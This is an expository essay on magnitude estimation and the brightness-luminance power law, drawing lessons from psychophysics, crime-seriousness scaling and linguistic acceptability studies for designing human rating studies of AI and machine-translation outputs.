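# Magnitude estimation for human ratings of AI output, and what the relation between brightness and luminance teaches about it

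## Luminance, brightness and the method of magnitude estimation

Magnitude estimation is a way of measuring impressions. People give each item in a series a number, so that an item that seems twice as strong gets a number twice as large. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens developed the method in the 1950s for sensations such as brightness and loudness. By the mid-1960s researchers were also using it for opinions, such as how serious a crime is.

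Magnitude estimation seems to suit a problem that developers of AI systems face. They often want to know how much better one model version's answer is than another's to the same question, for instance to judge whether a version that costs three times as much to run is worth having. Most rating schemes give only a ranking or a point on a short scale.

### The two usual ways of asking

In a category rating, the rater puts each answer into one of a few numbered classes, commonly from 1 for very poor to 5 for excellent, and the developer averages the results. The task is quick and needs almost no explanation. But a rater who has given one answer a 5 can't give a higher score to a later answer that is far better. The procedure also doesn't ensure that the step from 2 to 3 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5, so the developer can't tell how large an improvement a rise in the average from 3.9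 to 4.2 represents.

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers and picks the better one. Developers usually turn a large number of such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each competitor *i* a positive strength *s*ᵢ and sets the chance that *i* beats *j* at

P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

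A fitting program then finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. A competitor with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 three times in four. The 3 is only the odds of winning and doesn't mean that the competitor is three times as good. Suppose one system's answers are identical to another's except that they contain no spelling mistakes. Attentive raters will prefer them nearly every time, so the fitted strengths will be very far apart, although the improvement is small.

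### Luminance, brightness and two laws

Vision is useful for working out what an answer to "how much?" would look like, because an experimenter can measure the light separately from the impression. Luminance is the intensity of light from a surface, weighted by the eye's sensitivity to each wavelength, and a meter measures it in candelas per square metre. Brightness is how intense the light looks to an observer, which no meter can measure. In a fixed setting, brightness rises with luminance, but not in proportion to it. For example, adding a second identical lamp doubles the luminance of a wall but makes the wall look only somewhat brighter.

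The first formula for the relation came from the German scientist Gustav Fechner. Philosophers had long held that nobody could measure a sensation, because a sensation does not divide into parts. As Appalachian State University's *October 22, 1850* puts the puzzle, a quart of water is four cups of water, but a red is not four pinks added together. Fechner's way round this was to count just noticeable differences, the smallest changes a person can detect. By Weber's law, an older finding, the smallest detectable change is roughly a fixed fraction of the stimulus already present. If the fraction were 2 percent, going from 100 to 200 candelas per square metre would take 35 such steps, and so would going from 1,000 to 2,000. Fechner then assumed that every step adds the same amount of sensation. Counting steps upward from *L*₀, the faintest light the observer can detect, gives a logarithm:

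*B* = *k* · log(*L* / *L*₀),

where *B* is brightness, *L* is luminance and *k* is a constant that sets the unit.

Stevens rejected the assumption about equal steps. His power law is

*B* = *k* · *L*ⁿ,

where the exponent *n* differs from one sense to another. ASA Standards' *Stevens power law*, a definition from an acoustical glossary, states the contrast compactly: under the older law equal stimulus ratios give equal differences in sensation, and under Stevens's they give equal ratios of sensation. The power law rests on an assumption too. Stevens took people's numbers as fair reports of the ratios between their impressions, which later critics disputed.

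For a patch of light of moderate size seen in the dark, the exponent is about one third. Doubling the luminance therefore multiplies brightness by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Doubling the brightness requires 2³, or eight, times the luminance. The table below shows the results of both laws from the same two starting values, with brightness in arbitrary units.

| Luminance, as a multiple of the first light | Brightness under Stevens's law (*n* = 1/3) | Brightness under Fechner's law |
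|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 20 | 20 |
| 64 | 40 | 30 |
| 512 | 80 | 40 |

Both laws compress the range of luminance, and they are hard to tell apart over a narrow part of it. At the bottom of the table, their predictions differ by a factor of two.

The exponent varies with the stimulus and can be 1 or higher. *Stevens' Power Law*, a teaching page of the Rochester Institute of Technology, lists 1 for the length of a projected line, so a line twice as long looks twice as long, and 3.5 for an electric current through the fingers, so doubling the current makes the shock feel about 11 times as strong. For brightness, it lists 0.33 for a patch of light in the dark, 0.5 for a point of light and 1 for a point of light briefly flashed. The exponent for brightness therefore depends on the viewing conditions, and it also shifts with how the experimenter runs the session.

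Researchers find the exponent by taking logarithms of both sides, which turns the power law into a straight line:

log *B* = log *k* + *n* · log *L*.

The slope of the line is *n*, and two points are enough to estimate it roughly. Appalachian State University's *Steven's Power Law* gives an example with lifted weights. The lightest weight, 30 grams, got a median judgement of 3, and the heaviest, 4,750 grams, got 5,000. The weights differ by a factor of about 160 and the judgements by a factor of about 1,667, so perceived heaviness grows faster than weight, and *n* is log 1,667 divided by log 160, or 1.46.

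### How Stevens ran the method

Stevens (1958), in *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics*, described two versions of magnitude estimation. In one, the experimenter presents a first stimulus, the reference item, and assigns it a number, such as 10, which Stevens called the modulus. The observer then numbers every later stimulus in proportion, giving 20 to a light that looks twice as bright and 5 to one that looks half as bright. The other version has no reference item. The stimuli arrive in irregular order, and the observer chooses a unit and tries to keep to it. If one observer calls three lights 10, 20 and 40 and another calls them 3, 6 and 12, they have given the same judgement, because the ratios are the same.

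Stevens was wary of rules that restrict an observer's answers. An existing procedure asked people to split 100 points between two stimuli in the ratio of their impressions. Stevens saw little reason for this restriction, having often found that such constraints bias ratio judgements. (A slider from 0 to 100, common on rating websites, is a constraint of the same kind.) When observers can choose any numbers, the occasional observer gives numbers far from everyone else's, so Stevens summarised the results with the median, which a few extreme values hardly move. The geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers, was often close to the median.

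Ratio production reverses the task. The observer adjusts a light until it looks, say, half as bright as a standard, and the experimenter records the luminance. Stevens suspected that each method had its own biases and proposed using opposite biases to offset each other. *Brightness Scaling of White and Colored Stimuli* (1960) reports brightness scales obtained by both methods from dark-adapted observers who saw brief flashes of white and coloured light. Every scale followed a power law, and the scales from magnitude estimation agreed with those from ratio production.

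In a further check, observers gave no numbers. The experimenter set two lights, and the observer adjusted two sounds until the apparent ratio between them matched the apparent ratio between the lights. In the experiments Stevens cited, observers chose sounds in roughly the same physical ratio as the lights, as one would expect if loudness and brightness both follow power laws with similar exponents. This is limited evidence for power laws, because Fechner's law predicts the same kind of match if observers are equating differences instead, and Stevens conceded that an earlier experiment on loudness had raised doubts about whether people can distinguish equating ratios from equating differences.

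The instructions about what to judge matter as much as the numbers observers give. Stevens wanted observers to report how loud a tone sounded. Those who instead guessed how many decibels the earphone was producing made what psychologists called the stimulus error. Stevens observed that wool grading has the opposite aim, because a mill owner hopes the grader's verdict will reveal more about the wool than about the grader. AI developers collect ratings for both purposes, sometimes in one study. They ask for an impression with "How convincing did you find this answer?" and for a judgment of the answer itself with "How accurate is this answer?"

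### What arithmetic the numbers allow

Whether one output can be called "twice as good" as another depends on the kind of scale the ratings form. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years without agreeing on whether sensation could be measured. Stevens then introduced the terms for these kinds of scale in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), where he proposed classifying a scale by the changes its numbers can undergo without losing information.

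On an ordinal scale only order carries meaning, so any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original. This means that models can be compared by their median ratings, but not by their averages. Suppose one model receives three ratings of 3 and another receives ratings of 1, 2 and 5. The first model has the higher average, 3 against 2.67. If the top class is relabelled from 5 to 10, the order of the classes stays the same, but the second model's average rises to 4.33, which is now higher than the first model's. The medians are still 3 and 2.

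On an interval scale, differences between values are also meaningful. The unit and zero point are conventions, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so one may multiply every value by a constant and add another. Averages and standard deviations are meaningful on such a scale, but ratios are not. For example, 20 °C is not twice as warm as 10 °C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. On a ratio scale the zero is fixed too and only the unit is free, as with inches and feet, so "twice as much" and logarithms of the values have a definite meaning. Magnitude estimation aims at a ratio scale, whereas a five-point rating is ordinal unless someone shows that its steps are equal.

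Stevens allowed exceptions to this rule, noting that psychologists routinely averaged ordinal data and often got useful results. The averages go wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Some statisticians have rejected the scheme itself. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complained that people who build it into statistical software ignore both early criticisms of it and decades of later work in data analysis. A designer of a rating study can accept much of that and still ask, as Stevens did, whether a conclusion would hold after a harmless relabelling of the numbers.

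### Amount and kind

Stevens (1957), in *On the psychophysical law*, divided attributes into two classes and expected magnitude estimation to give different sorts of results for each. Prothetic attributes, such as loudness, brightness, heaviness, duration and apparent length, concern amount. Metathetic attributes, such as pitch, the position of a point and the tilt of a line, concern kind or position. Stevens linked the division to the nervous system, where a louder tone adds to existing excitation, whereas a higher tone replaces excitation in one place with excitation in another. Too little physiology was known to prove this in general, so Stevens preferred to sort attributes by the patterns in people's judgements of them.

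The main test is whether just noticeable differences feel equal in size, as Fechner assumed. They roughly do for pitch, but for amounts such as brightness they grow as the impression gets stronger. Under the power law with an exponent of one third, a 2 percent rise in luminance raises brightness by about 0.7 percent, which is a larger increase when the impression is already strong. Judgements of amount also depend more on the order of presentation. In one experiment that Stevens described, listeners divided a 40-decibel range into four steps that sounded equal. They set the midpoint 5 to 8 decibels higher when they heard the series in ascending order than in descending order.

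The distinction affects both of the usual ways of rating AI answers. When people sort amounts into categories, they make the categories narrower at the weak end, where they can tell small differences apart, and wider at the strong end. Category ratings plotted against magnitude estimates therefore rise steeply and then flatten. Stevens reported this curve for nine attributes of amount. The two scales can agree for attributes of kind if the experimenter neutralises other influences, such as the spacing of the stimuli. If the quality of an answer behaves like an amount, the step from 4 to 5 on a five-point scale represents a larger difference in quality than the step from 1 to 2, and average ratings will understate the lead of the best systems.

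Methods that infer distance from how often people disagree about or confuse two items run into the same difficulty. Stevens gave an example in sones, a unit of perceived loudness. Listeners would confuse tones of 100 and 101 sones more often than tones of 1 and 1.5 sones, so a score built from confusions would put the first pair closer together, although it is twice as far apart in sones. Stevens considered a way to repair this. If the scatter of judgements grows in proportion to the impression, equal steps in a score built from pairwise choices might represent equal ratios of impression. A ten-point lead would then mean the same multiple anywhere on the scale. The choices alone would still not determine that multiple, because raising every magnitude to the same power keeps equal ratios equal.

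The apparent length of an AI answer is an amount, while a legal tone differs from a medical one in kind. Overall quality is harder to classify because it may mix several attributes of both types.

### From lights to the seriousness of crimes

Researchers used pairwise comparison to measure moral opinion long before they used magnitude estimation. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone had 266 students compare offences two at a time and used their choices to scale the offences by seriousness. Stevens (1966) extended magnitude estimation to attitudes and opinions in *A metric for the social consensus*, a review article in *Science*. Survey researchers then adopted the method. *Direct Magnitude Estimation Scales in Public Opinion Surveys* describes three telephone polls of registered voters in Santa Clara County, California, each with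 between 226 and 431 respondents. The method worked over the phone with good reliability.

The most developed case was crime. In a study published in 1964 by the criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang, nearly 800 police officers, students and juvenile court judges rated 141 offences, using methods borrowed from Stevens. Akman, Normandeau and Turner (1967), in *The Measurement of Delinquency in Canada*, repeated the final stage with 2,745 people, with advice from Stevens. Their reference offence, in which a man steals an unlocked car and abandons it undamaged, had a score of 10. Respondents scored 14 other offences against it, each on its own page and in random order. They could use any number above zero, whole or fractional, and the researchers asked them for their own views, regardless of the law or the courts.

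One of the 14 offences, taking a car that was recovered undamaged, was almost identical to the reference item. It scored 10.39, which suggests that people were following the instructions. Theft of $5 scored 5.69, and an assault that killed the victim scored 196.86, about 35 times as much. When Akman and colleagues plotted one group's scores against another's on logarithmic axes, the points lay close to a straight line, usually with a slope near 1. English-speaking and French-speaking students in provinces thousands of kilometres apart broadly agreed on the ratios as well as the order.

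Five of the offences were plain thefts that differed only in the sum taken, and these come closest to the experiments with light. The sum can be counted without asking for anyone's impression, just as luminance can be measured without asking how bright a light looks. In the Canadian scores, a theft of $5,000 was 5.6 times as serious as a theft of $5. Since the sum increased a thousandfold, the exponent is about 0.25, a little below the one for brightness. For assault or rape there is no such quantity to plot the scores against, so researchers can only compare one group of raters with another.

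Those comparisons do not always agree as closely as they did within Canada. Normandeau (1966), in *The Measurement of Delinquency in Montreal*, compared the scores of 232 French Canadian students with those of 105 students in Philadelphia. The two groups' scores again fell near a straight line on logarithmic axes, but its slope was far from 1. If the Philadelphia students rated one offense three times as serious as another, the Montreal students rated it about five times as serious. The Philadelphia students rated the $5,000 theft 3.1 times as serious as the $5 theft, and the Montreal students rated it 13.8 times as serious, which puts the exponents for money at roughly 0.17 and 0.38. Normandeau interpreted the gap as a cultural difference, with concern growing faster in Montreal. The Montreal students may equally have felt much as the Philadelphia students did about the two thefts but spread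 their numbers more widely, and we cannot tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

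## What a brightness experiment reveals about raters' numbers

With lights, unlike crimes, an experimenter can show people the same items alongside different ones and measure how much their numbers change. Van de Perre, Smet and colleagues at KU Leuven did this with grey discs on a calibrated monitor in *A comparison of partition scaling and magnitude estimation for brightness scaling* (2020). The exponent depended heavily on which other discs were in the set.

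### The same discs in four sets

Fifteen observers sat in a dark room, about 60 centimetres from the screen. Each trial showed two discs side by side. The reference disc's brightness was defined as 100, and the observer gave the other disc's brightness a number in proportion. Observers took eight seconds on average to answer.

The observers did this for four ranges of luminance. The full range ran from 5 to 175 candelas per square metre, and the other three each covered a part of it, with some overlap between neighbours. Each range had its own reference disc, of medium luminance for that range. An observer judged 11 luminances per range, three of them again as a check, with the reference disc once on the left and once on the right. That made 28 judgements per range and 112 in all. The researchers then looked for the exponent *n* that best fitted

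number / 100 = (*L* / *L*ref)ⁿ,

where *L* is the luminance of the judged disc and *L*ref that of the reference disc. If the exponent were a fixed property of vision, all four ranges would give the same value.

| Range | Luminance, in candelas per square metre | Exponent, individual answers | R², individual answers | R², averaged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5 to 175 | 0.450 | 0.720 | 0.993 |
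| Low | 5 to 82.3 | 0.315 | 0.587 | 0.983 |
| Middle | 51.4 to 128.6 | 0.336 | 0.369 | 0.984 |
| High | 97.7 to 175 | 0.385 | 0.357 | 0.976 |

(R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the fitted curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.)

The exponent is 0.450 for the full range (95 percent confidence interval 0.427 to 0.472) and 0.315 for the low range (0.294 to 0.337), a difference too large to attribute to chance. A tenfold rise in luminance makes a disc look 10^0.450, or 2.8, times as bright with the full-range exponent, but only 2.1 times as bright with the low-range one. Both exponents come from the same 15 people at the same monitor, and the full range includes all of the low range.

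The same observers also used an older method, partition scaling, which requires no numbers. The screen shows a dim disc, a bright disc and a third disc between them, and the observer adjusts the third until its brightness looks halfway between the other two. The observer then splits each half in the same way, and then each quarter, which gives nine luminances separated by eight steps that look equal. Each observer made 112 of these settings, the same as the number of numerical judgements. Van de Perre, Ryckaert and colleagues had already published these results in *Derivation of Brightness Scales Using Partition Scaling* (2019).

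Partition scaling gave exponents of 0.403 for the full range and 0.490 for the low range, which were not significantly different. When Van de Perre and colleagues pooled the two ranges, the methods gave nearly the same exponent, 0.414 for partition scaling and 0.385 for magnitude estimation. Partition scaling fit the data much better, with an R² of about 0.94 in both ranges, and they concluded that it was the more robust method. The better fit probably deserves less weight than they gave it. When someone sets a disc halfway between two others, it can hardly come out brighter than the bright one or dimmer than the dim one, so the procedure itself keeps the points near a smooth curve. The method also can't be applied to written answers, because observers must adjust something until it looks halfway, and nobody can adjust the quality of an answer the way they can turn up a light.

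### How the rest of the set changes a number

A range effect is a change in the fitted exponent caused by how wide a range of items the rater sees. *On scales of sensation* (Marks, 1974) notes that a narrower range usually gives a larger exponent, possibly because people use the same spread of numbers whatever they see. Suppose an observer's highest number is always five times the lowest. Over the full Leuven range, where luminance varies 35-fold, the exponent would be log 5 / log 35, or 0.45. Over the low range, where luminance varies about 16-fold, it would be 0.57. A 1968 review attributed about a third of the variance in Stevens's published exponents to range alone.

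At Leuven the effect went the other way, and the wider range had the larger exponent. Session order may be part of the reason, because every observer judged the full range first. In *Pervasiveness and magnitude of context effects*, Foley, Cross and O'Reilly (1990) found that people judging projected triangles gave numbers that rose more steeply over whichever set came first. For one set of small triangles, the exponent was 0.81 among students who began with it and 0.62 among students who had already judged a set of large ones. The Leuven design cannot separate the effect of the range's width from the effect of its place in the session. Range effects can run in either direction, so no standard correction will remove them.

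In a rating study, the equivalent of a narrow range is a batch that contains only good answers. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) tested such batches, starting from an earlier test in which listeners had rated voices from 187 sources, mostly speech synthesisers, on a five-point scale. New listeners rated only the better half, others only the best quarter, and so on down to the best 11. No sample from those 11 had received the lowest rating in the original test, but many did when listeners heard only the top 11, and one system's average fell by 1.28 points. Listeners still gave high ratings more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality. The narrowest batch also revealed 25 statistically significant differences between pairs of the top 11, where the original test had found two.

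This is a serious problem for anyone who follows ratings over time. Cooper and Yamagishi point to the speech synthesiser Tacotron 2, which scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a study from 2020 and 3.01 in one from 2022. The three studies used different listeners, sentences and training data, so the fall proves little by itself. But in another comparison, listeners rated three older systems one point lower when they heard them alongside modern ones, although the order of the older systems stayed the same. So an AI developer's system may have improved a good deal even if its average rating has held steady for two years.

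Magnitude estimation has no top class to limit raters, but their numbers still depend on the set of items they judge. Raters tend to centre their numbers on the middle of the set, which makes the numbers too high for weak items and too low for strong ones. This is called centring bias. Van de Perre and colleagues saw it when they multiplied the brightness numbers from each partial range by a constant to put them on one scale. The scaled numbers were too low for discs at the top of the low range and too high for discs at the bottom of the middle range, although some of these discs had the same luminance.

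Instructions do not seem to prevent this. In a second experiment, Foley and colleagues told 20 students to concentrate on each triangle and not to worry about their earlier numbers. Half began with the five smallest triangles and half with the five largest, and then they swapped. The students who began with the small triangles gave numbers that were on average 2.6 times as large as the other group's for the same ten triangles. Foley and colleagues suggest that people start near the middle of the numbers they have in mind, to leave room for higher and lower ones. If so, raters who saw a batch of only good answers would give a typical one a middling number, and the batch would look no better than an ordinary one.

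A reference item should help, because it gives raters a fixed point outside the batch, but it may not be enough. Cooper and Yamagishi cite listening tests in which the comparison samples stayed the same but the scores still shifted with the proportion of better and worse samples around them. The position of the reference item matters too. Bernasconi and Seri (2016), in *What are we estimating when we fit Stevens' power law?*, review experiments in which the exponent was larger when the reference came from the middle of the range than when it came from either end.

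Sequence effects are shifts in a rating caused by the items just before it. An ordinary answer that follows a terrible one may get too high a number, because the rater notices the difference (contrast), or too low a number, because some of the bad impression carries over (assimilation). *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) lists evidence of both from sports competitions and the *Idol* singing contests, so a designer can't assume one direction. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports an example of contrast. One annotator who scored texts for subjectivity noticed that texts tended to get lower scores after several highly subjective ones in a row than they would have after objective ones.

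The usual remedy is to give every rater a different random order. This keeps any item from having a favorable position across the whole study, but order still adds noise to each rater's numbers. The Estonian annotators each had their own random order, and the dataset's creators suspect that this explains part of their disagreement.

### Good fits from judgements that people could hardly make

Even in the high range, the curve accounts for 97.6 percent of the variation in the averaged answers (last column of the table). When fitted to the individual answers, it accounts for only 36 percent. The observers told the researchers that they could sometimes barely see a difference between the discs in this range. The brightest disc had only 1.8 times the luminance of the dimmest, which at an exponent of 0.385 makes it look 25 percent brighter, and all 11 discs had to fit within that 25 percent.

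A small technical point explains some of the gap: the averaged fits had two adjustable constants and the individual fits had one. The rest comes from the averaging, and Bernasconi and Seri worked out why. The simplest case is a group of *J* raters who all follow the same power law, with independent errors of equal size. Their formulas then imply that

R² of the averages = *J* · R² / (1 + (*J* − 1) · R²),

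where the R² on the right is the one for individual answers. With 15 raters and an individual R² of 0.36, the averages reach 0.89, although nobody has judged any better.

Averaging can also hide that individual raters do not follow a power law. If one rater's curve on logarithmic axes bends upwards and another's bends downwards by the same amount, their average is the straight line of a power law, and a researcher who sees only the average will report a power law that describes neither rater. Bernasconi and Seri illustrate the effect of averaging with an older loudness experiment, in which six listeners each judged 20 tones. The correlation between tone and number, both in logarithms, averaged 0.989 across the individual listeners but was 0.998 for their averaged answers, higher than for any single listener.

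The same experiment also shows that pooling answers can make good judgements look poor. When Bernasconi and Seri pooled all 120 answers without averaging, the correlation fell to 0.844 because the listeners' numbers differed, although each listener's own answers lay close to a line. A low R² for pooled answers can therefore mean either that raters could not do the task or that they did it on different scales, and only a separate fit for each rater can distinguish the two. Even a good individual fit is modest evidence for the power law in particular, since a power function comes close to almost any curve that rises steadily.

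Consistency can also mislead. At Leuven, observers repeated their own answers more closely in the high range than in the full range. The researchers' index of disagreement for repeated discs, where 0 means identical answers, was about 0.13 in the full range and about 0.045 in the high range. Observers also agreed more with one another in the high range, probably because people who saw hardly any difference kept answering with numbers close to 100. Raters who cannot tell ten AI answers apart, and who give all of them roughly the reference number, will also score very well on a consistency check.

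### From luminance to brightness to number

An exponent from magnitude estimation describes how people's numbers grow with luminance, whereas the researcher wants to know how brightness grows. There are two steps between the light and the number. The visual system turns luminance into an impression of brightness, and the observer turns that impression into a number. Suppose both steps follow a power law:

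*B* = *k* · *L*ⁿ and *N* = *c* · *B*ᵐ,

where *L* is luminance, *B* is brightness, *N* is the number, and *k* and *c* are constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives

*N* = *c* · *k*ᵐ · *L*ⁿᵐ.

On logarithmic axes the slope of the line is the product *nm*, and the data alone can't separate *n* from *m*. The Leuven exponent of 0.45 could come from *n* = 0.45 and *m* = 1, from *n* = 0.6 and *m* = 0.75, or from *n* = 0.33 and *m* = 1.36. Stevens in effect assumed that *m* was 1. By the late 1960s other psychologists were fitting models with a separate exponent for numbers. Vincent, Maertens and Aguilar (2024), in *What Fechner could not do*, call the two steps encoding and decoding, and point out that researchers can estimate one only by assuming something about the other.

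Many of the puzzles in this field are about whether a difference in results comes from how people perceive things or from how they use numbers. Exponents, for example, differ between people by a factor of two or more. In one brightness study that Van de Perre and colleagues cite, they ran from 0.14 to 0.46 across nine observers. The drop from 0.450 to 0.315 at Leuven could be a change in *n* or a 30 percent fall in *m*. The gap between the Montreal and Philadelphia students over stolen money could also have either cause.

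In a rating study, a rater who gives one answer twice the number of another may not find it twice as good. A rater with *m* = 1 doubles the number when an answer seems twice as good, but a rater with *m* = 0.5 doubles it only when the answer seems four times as good. The numbers still show how the rater ranks the answers, because any positive *m* preserves their order. Some comparisons of exponents also remain valid. If the same people judge two kinds of light and use numbers in the same way for both, dividing one exponent by the other cancels *m*, and the ratio shows how much faster brightness grows for the first kind.

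Partition scaling partly avoids this problem, because its observers give no numbers and so have no *m*. If we take its pooled exponent of 0.414 as *n*, the 0.385 from magnitude estimation implies an *m* of about 0.93, which would mean that the Leuven observers, on average, used numbers almost in proportion to their impressions. This inference holds only if people judge midpoints and ratios from the same impression, which Marks denied. In the loudness experiments Marks collected, the median exponent was 0.54 for ratio methods and 0.27 for interval methods. Marks concluded that people have two scales, one for how strong a sensation is and one for how different two sensations are. The Leuven results for brightness show no such two-to-one gap.

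In a pilot study, Yang and Chen (2026) fitted Stevens exponents to the numbers that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave for simple chart elements. The exponents were close to 1 for length, area and angle, about 0.88 for the lightness of grey squares, and negative for three colour scales. The 0.88 is not comparable with human exponents for brightness, because the researchers varied the squares on a lightness scale that already accounts for human vision.

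### When the impression itself changes

So far, an item's luminance has determined its brightness for a given observer, but brightness can also depend on the item's surroundings. In White's illusion, which White described in 1979, two identical grey patches lie on a pattern of black and white bars, and the patch on a black bar looks lighter than the patch on a white bar.

Vincent and colleagues measured the illusion without asking for numbers. Eight observers, including three of the researchers, each looked at 2,850 pairs of patches and pressed a button for the brighter one. The patches had ten levels of luminance and appeared on black or white bars. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate two brightness scales for each observer, one for each kind of bar. Patches on black bars had higher brightness values at almost every luminance. The effect was largest at medium luminances,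 although one observer showed hardly any. In a separate task, the observers adjusted one patch until it matched another, and the scales closely predicted the settings of seven of the eight.

The observers only chose the brighter patch, so their use of numbers cannot explain the result. The bars had changed how bright the patches looked. In *Testing a unified framework for perceived magnitude and integrated sensitivity*, Toledo Cohen (2025) had nine people rate such patches from 0 for black to 100 for white. Over most of the luminance range, they rated patches on black bars higher, but at high luminances the order reversed. The choices in the earlier experiment showed no general reversal of this kind, so the rating task may have caused it, though the observers were different people.

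If a rater gives high numbers to everything, a designer can correct for that afterwards. But a clear answer may really seem clearer beside a rambling one, just as a grey patch really looks lighter on a black bar. The rater's number then accurately reflects the impression, and rescaling it will not recover how the answer would have seemed to a user who read it alone.

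## Choosing what to have judged and finding something to check it against

The first choice in a rating study is which attribute the raters should judge. The Leuven researchers could check brightness ratings against a meter reading for every disc. No meter measures how clear an AI answer is, so if two groups of raters disagree about clarity, nothing outside their ratings shows which group is closer to the truth.

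A designer can ask three questions about any attribute:

1. Does it come in amounts?
2. Is it one thing?
3. Can something be counted or measured that it should track?

Tone varies in kind rather than amount, but raters can judge how friendly each answer is. A narrower question often gives them an amount to judge in this way. Some qualities have an upper limit, so a faultless sentence can't become twice as grammatical, even though raters can always give a higher number. In such cases it may be better to ask about a fault such as awkwardness, which has a natural zero and no obvious upper limit.

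If an attribute combines several qualities, a single score doesn't show how each rater weighted them. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional translators score eight Russian translations of each English passage, separately for accuracy and for fluency. The human translation came first for fluency but third for accuracy, behind the systems Dubformer and Claude 3.5. When Popov and colleagues averaged the two scores, the human translation got 83.94 and Dubformer 83.87, so a rater who gave accuracy slightly more weight would put Dubformer ahead.

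Factor analysis, a statistical method that groups ratings that rise and fall together, can help show how many things an attribute contains. In *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*, Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026) asked German speakers to rate machine translations and summaries on about 20 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as precise and vague. They found four dimensions for each kind of text. For translations, these were precision, complexity, grammaticality and transparency. The first dimension accounted for 53 percent of the variance, so the ratings have much in common. The other three are less secure, since grammaticality and transparency each rest on a single pair of adjectives. Pham and colleagues told participants to ignore the content as far as they could, so the four dimensions don't cover whether a text is true.

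### Counting broken rules of word order

By the 1990s linguists were using magnitude estimation to measure acceptability, which is how natural a sentence sounds to a native speaker. No instrument measures a quantity that acceptability should track, so *A Psychophysical Law for Linguistic Judgments* (Keller, 2003) proposed comparing acceptability with the number of grammatical rules a sentence breaks.

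Keller used German subordinate clauses, as in "I believe that the producer will suggest the actor to the director". Three rules govern their word order: the verb comes last, the subject comes before the objects, and pronouns come before full noun phrases. Keller reordered the words to make 24 conditions, each with between zero and five violations of these rules. After practising on the lengths of lines, 34 native speakers each judged one sentence per condition, mixed with 24 other sentences. Each speaker chose a number for a reference sentence of medium acceptability, and Keller divided the speaker's other numbers by that one, so a score of 1 means as acceptable as the reference.

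The best-fitting curve was

acceptability = 2.21 − 1.21 × *S*^0.36,

where *S* is the number of violations.

| Violations (*S*) | *S*^0.36 | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.21 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 1.65 | 0.22 |

The first violation lowers acceptability by 1.21 and the second by only 0.34. Under the formula, the acceptability lost from the ceiling of 2.21 is 1.21 × *S*^0.36, where *S* is the number of violations. This has the same form as Stevens's law for brightness, and the exponent is close to the one for a patch of light in the dark.

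The pattern looks different in ratios. The first violation divides acceptability by 2.2 and the second by 1.5, but the fifth, which takes it from 0.22 to 0.05, divides it by more than 4. The formula gives a negative number for six violations. It therefore describes differences within the tested range better than it describes ratios. Whether the ratios between speakers' numbers are meaningful needs a separate test.

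Counting every violation as equal is also too simple, because a misplaced verb sounds much worse than a misplaced pronoun. Keller gave each rule its own weight and fitted

acceptability = 2.25 − (1.38 × subject + 0.84 × pronoun + 3.78 × verb)^0.38,

where each word stands for the number of violations of that rule. One misplaced pronoun gives an acceptability of 1.31, one misplaced subject 1.12 and one misplaced verb 0.59. The correlation between formula and data, adjusted for the number of constants, rose from 0.78 to 0.85.

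There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on this law. It rests on 24 points, each an average over speakers, and Keller acknowledged the doubts about power laws fitted to averages. The ceiling is a third adjustable constant, which the law for brightness doesn't need. A straight line, on which each rule violation has the same effect, fits only somewhat worse, with an adjusted correlation of 0.67 without weights and 0.73 with them. Keller counted the unweighted curve's advantage as significant on a one-tailed test, but the reported *t* of 1.68 is just under the usual cut-off of 1.71 for 24 degrees of freedom. The weighted curve's advantage was clearer, with a *t* of 2.62.

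Keller also fitted the weighted formula to seven earlier sets of judgements on German, Greek and English. The curve fitted significantly better than the line in five of them. The exponents ran from 0.14 to 0.83, and one experiment on Greek word order gave 0.83 for sentences shown alone and 0.30 for sentences shown in a context. Keller treated the two extreme values as outliers and put the exponent for acceptability at about 0.36. Exponents for brightness also vary with the conditions, so the spread doesn't rule out the curve, but it makes a single exponent for acceptability hard to defend.

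A count of broken rules is also less independent of human judgement than a meter reading, because linguists work out the rules partly from their own sense of what sounds right. Once the rules are fixed, though, anyone can count violations without asking the 34 speakers, so the unweighted count is a fair measure to compare their judgements with. The weighted sum lacks that independence because its weights come from those judgements.

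### Marking errors in translations

In machine translation, counting errors is routine. The Conference on Machine Translation, known as WMT, compares systems every year. One of its methods is Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. A professional translator marks each stretch of text that contains an error, labels it minor or major and assigns it a category such as mistranslation or grammar. A formula then produces the score. In the standard version that Popov and colleagues give, it is

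5 × (number of major errors) + (number of minor errors),

so a passage with one major and three minor errors scores 8, and lower is better. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) applied MQM to ten of the best sets of translations from WMT's 2020 competition, human ones among them, in each of two language pairs, and collected ratings on a seven-point scale for comparison.

The formula is linear, so the fifth minor error adds as much as the first. If readers of translations react as Keller's speakers did, the formula will exaggerate how much worse a bad translation seems than a mediocre one.

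Error span annotation (ESA) is a simpler method that drops the categories. The annotator marks minor and major errors and then gives the passage a score from 0 to 100. WMT ranks the systems by this score, which isn't computed from the marks. Marking errors is meant to make annotators look closely before they score, which probably improves the score. But the same person's marks can't be used to check the score, because someone who has just highlighted six errors is unlikely to give a 95. In a study that tests ratings against error counts, different people should do the rating and the counting.

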